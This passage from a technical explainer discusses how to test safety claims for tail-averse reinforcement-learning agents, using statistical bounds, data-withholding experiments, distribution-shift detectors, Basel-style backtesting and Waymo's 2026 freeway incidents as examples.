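The bound holds because the shortfall below z₀ is zero in all other episodes and cannot exceed z₀ − L. With z₀ = 5, L = −20 and no collisions in 1,000 drives, p̄ is 0.003 and the CVaR at 1% is at least 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5. One collision raises p̄ to 0.0047 and lowers the bound to about −6.8. With 300 clean drives or fewer, the bound is no better than L = −20, which was known before the test.

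Choosing z₀ after seeing the results would invalidate the bound. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can lie from the true one, covers every z₀ at once. However, at α = 0.01, a bound based on it gives no information until the test has about 15,000 episodes. If there is no known limit on how bad a return could be, no number of episodes is enough to bound the CVaR without further assumptions.

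### Withholding data and returning it

Developers can test a signal of model ignorance by creating a gap in the data themselves:

1. Choose a region, such as crossing traffic above a certain speed, and remove every record of it from the training data.
2. Train the system from scratch. Measure the signal inside and outside the region, along with the true error of the predictions.
3. Return the records in stages, for example 10, 100 and then 1,000, and retrain each time.
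4. As a control, start again from the reduced dataset and add the same numbers of records from outside the region.

At step 2, the signal should rise in the region and follow the true error from state to state. At step 3 it should fall as the error falls, and at step 4 it should stay high if the error does. Young's eight networks would have failed this control, because their disagreement vanished while they trained on data that didn't contain the answer.

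A method can pass one part of the test and fail another. Charpentier and colleagues tracked four estimates of ignorance during training, each of which should have fallen as the agent gained experience. Only the evidential network's estimate fell. The other three rose or failed to settle, including the one from deep kernel learning, which had been very good at detecting random inputs. This may be partly because an agent visits different states as its policy changes, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

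Developers also tend to withhold regions containing dangers they have already thought of. If the alarm works in all ten withheld regions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 26%, even if those regions are a random sample of the gaps the agent will encounter. At least one withheld region should closely resemble the remaining data, as the icy ramp resembled a smooth floor.

### Varying noise and coverage independently

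If the withheld region is also noisy, a signal can pass the test by responding to the noise. Testers can detect this by varying the noise and the amount of data separately, as in the four-way test suggested for the drone's alarm. The table shows the ideal values in a simple case, where a model estimates a region's mean outcome by averaging the records from that region.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Records | Spread of outcomes | Typical error of the estimated mean |
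|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 |

At either noise level, a hundred times more data should reduce an ignorance signal about tenfold, while a measure of spread should stay the same. The calm region with 10 records and the noisy region with 1,000 have the same error, so a good ignorance signal is about the same in both, but a spread signal is ten times higher in the noisy region.

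For the same number of records, noise makes the estimated mean less accurate, so an ignorance signal can reasonably respond to noise. The test should therefore compare the signal with the measured error in all four cases.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on two groups of states, one common and predictable and the other rare and unpredictable. They chose these groups because they count unpredictable states as out-of-distribution, but a detector that responded only to noise could score well on such a test.

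The full design is practical for small systems. Ten withheld regions at two noise levels, plus the complete dataset at each level, take 22 training runs. If each run took 72 hours, as the truck's ensemble did, the full set would take 66 days on one desktop computer or three days on 22 computers. Returning the data in stages adds runs, but a team could limit this to two or three regions. For a system that costs millions to train, the team would have to use smaller versions and argue that the results carry over.

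### New environments and two kinds of alarm error

A claim about distribution shift must specify the shifts it covers so that someone can test it, as in "robust to cart masses between 0.5 and 2 kilograms" rather than "robust to new conditions." The test must use environments that played no part in training. If the system has an alarm, the test must also measure both false alarms and missed shifts.

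Prashant and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar states from changed environments, where the states look ordinary but the agent's actions have different effects. They ran 2,000 episodes on each of four simulated tasks. Half the episodes were unaltered, a quarter had randomly disturbed actions and a quarter had changed physical parameters such as gravity. The table gives the AUC for two of the detectors. UBOOD measures uncertainty about value by switching off random parts of a network. COTD, the researchers' own method, uses five networks that learn which state normally follows which.

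| Task | UBOOD, unfamiliar states | UBOOD, changed parameters | COTD, unfamiliar states | COTD, changed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CartPole | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

On Ant, the value-based detector recognised unfamiliar states well but was worse than guessing at detecting changed physics. A developer who reported only the 0.88 for unfamiliar states would badly mislead readers.

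The paper also says that its detector guarantees a chosen detection rate, but the threshold is based entirely on errors in the training environment. With one network and a target detection rate of 95%, the procedure sets the threshold so low that about 95% of ordinary transitions would also trigger the alarm. The paper acknowledges that false alarms are frequent, and reduces them by using five networks, which must all exceed the threshold. A detection rate is uninformative without the false alarm rate, because an alarm that is always on also has a perfect detection rate.

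False alarms also matter more in use than in a test where half the episodes are changed. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of changed episodes and goes off in 10% of ordinary ones. If one episode in a hundred is changed, only about one alarm in twelve is real, and operators may well start to ignore them.

Many episodes in a few environments are weak evidence about other environments. If a treatment policy had kept nine unseen patients safe for a year each, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of patients it fails would still be 28%, because all 3,285 days of data come from only nine patients. With no failures, a team needs 29 environments to bring the limit below 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. These figures assume a random sample from the places where the agent will work. Ten variations of one simulator that all omit the same physics are closer to one independent environment than to ten.

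### How regulators check a bank's risk model

Developers can check for misspecification by comparing a model's forecasts with what happens, but they can't detect it from the model alone. Bank regulators have made this comparison routine and set fixed consequences for the results.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank that uses its own risk model to forecast its value-at-risk every trading day. At the 99% level, this is the amount that the next day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

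| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | The capital multiplier stays at 1.5 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | The multiplier rises to between 1.7 and 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | The multiplier rises to 2, or the regulator bans the model |

The bank has to explain every exception in writing. A day counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate the forecast or the loss, so missing data can't improve its record. The bank also counts exceptions both for its actual results and for the results it would have had without any trading during the day, and the higher count applies. The second count separates the model's errors from the effects of the traders' later decisions.

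There are three zones because no single pass mark works. The table, from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, gives the chances of a wrong verdict for three possible marks.

| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | Model with 2% exceptions accepted | Model with 3% exceptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
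| 10 exceptions | below 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Even under the strictest of these thresholds, a model with twice the promised rate of bad days passes almost half the time. These probabilities also assume that days are independent, but bad days in markets tend to cluster.

An agent's developers could copy the routine by recording the predicted 1% quantile of the return before each episode, then counting how often the actual return was lower. This directly tests the critic or nominal model in the conditions of use. But an exception may be a crash, so the first 250 episodes should take place at low speed or with a human ready to take over.

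Counting exceptions ignores their size, as value-at-risk does, but the capital requirement in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* depends on expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Developers who make a claim about CVaR should therefore also compare the average return in the exceptions with the average the model predicted for them.

The same rules require banks to calculate expected shortfall for a year of severe stress, taken from a history that goes back at least to 2007, so a calm recent year can't make extreme losses look small. For losses from borrowers' defaults, banks estimate a loss they should exceed in only one year in a thousand. The Basel Committee says that standard backtests can't robustly validate such an estimate, so banks have to rely on stress tests and other indirect methods, and must include events that have never happened.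 Someone who claims that an agent has a one-in-a-million failure rate usually has to rely on indirect methods too, for the same reason.

### Rival models and outcomes outside the reward

The bank rules also include a test for factors missing from the risk model. A trading desk has its own system for valuing everything it holds, usually in more detail than the risk model. Each day the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss with both. To get a green result, the two series must have a rank correlation above 0.8 and closely matching distributions over 250 days. If the correlation is below 0.7 or the distributions are too different, the desk loses permission to use the model.

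A rival to the agent's model could have cars arrive in groups of six, as they did at the junction with the traffic light up the street. Suppose an average of six cars arrive each minute. If they arrive independently, as the agent's model assumed, about one minute in 400 has no cars. If they arrive in groups of six at irregular times, averaging one group a minute, 37% of minutes have none. Average traffic is the same in both models, but an hour of observation at the roadside would easily distinguish them. The developers can then run the policy in the better model and measure the tail again.

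Comparing predicted and actual returns may not detect a harm that the reward function leaves out. If the reward ignores cyclists, the two can match perfectly while the car injures people. Somebody has to record injuries, complaints and near misses without using the reward function, then check whether the worst events also have the lowest returns. For a chatbot, this would mean having people judge a sample of answers with enough time to check the facts, which the original raters may not have had.

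### Waymo's crash record and a construction closure

A good overall safety record can leave an important situation almost untested, even when the record counts real injuries. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 841 fewer crashes, far too many to be explained by chance.

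On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

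Both the crash record and the ban can be justified. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to compare statistically. Waymo also says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in the crash figures even if those had included freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, lists 13 earlier entries into freeway construction zones in April and May. The stated cause is that the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is an error in the car's model of the road, and the second is closer to a misspecified objective. Driving more miles on city streets would probably not reveal either. All the affected cars had new software by 29 June, yet the problem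 recurred in November. A better test of the next fix would use a random sample of closures with new layouts. If the cars stayed out of all 59 closures in such a sample, they would still enter at most about 5% of closures of this kind.

The overall figure also depends on what researchers count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied roughly 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The institute found the smallest reduction in San Francisco, at 35% (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, the largest of any city it lists. These figures measure different things, so a claim has to specify the type of crash and the comparison group.

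Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, adds that the software keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles may come from an older system. Before it releases a new version, Waymo uses a separate safety case, not the crash data, to argue that the version is safe enough.

Neither Waymo's safety claim nor the ban concerns CVaR, and the incidents are not evidence for or against tail-averse policies. But a developer who tested such a policy mainly in easy conditions and reported one overall failure rate would leave the same gap in the evidence.

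### What the driving standards ask for

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case. Developers have to identify the hazards, argue that they have dealt with them, and monitor indicators after release that would reveal a false assumption. The standard doesn't prescribe a pass mark or a training method. A count of outcomes that fall beyond the predicted quantile would make a good indicator.

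ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with the situation, such as low sun blinding a camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

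Testing the policy on fresh episodes measures its risk in known scenarios. Withheld data and new environments help find scenarios the developers missed, though imperfectly, since the developers know what they withheld. For either kind of uncertainty, training the policy to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) could be part of the design, but the safety case would still need these tests.

### A claim no stronger than its evidence

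"The policy is safe because it is tail-averse" names no conditions, no failures and no measurements. A better claim has slots for all of them:

> *Policy and version* had *number* failures of *type* when tested in *number* environments drawn from *population* under *conditions*. With *level* confidence, the policy would fail the same test in at most *share* of such environments. When *data* was withheld from training, the alarm missed *share* of unfamiliar cases and had a false alarm rate of *share*. The tests did not cover *exclusions*. The claim lapses if *event*.

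For the car at the junction, an invented but realistic version might read:

> In dry daylight, Version 4 made 50 crossings at each of 60 junctions drawn at random from the city's junctions with blocked views. It touched no vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the city's junctions with blocked views would produce a collision in the same test. When all cars above 15 m/s were withheld from training, the alarm missed 3 of 200 such cars and went off in 12 of 3,000 ordinary crossings. The tests did not cover night, rain or snow. The claim lapses if the software changes, or if five returns in any 250 crossings fall below the predicted 1% quantile.

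The third sentence of the example is deliberately narrow. At a junction with a 1% collision risk per crossing, 50 crossings would still be collision-free about 60% of the time, so passing doesn't show that a junction is safe. The team would need more crossings at each junction to say more about that junction, and more junctions to say more about the city.

In describing the design, the developers can add that the policy maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 in their simulator. To claim that tail-aversion made the car safer, they need to compare it with a second policy, trained in the same way except that it maximises the mean return, and tested at the same 60 junctions.
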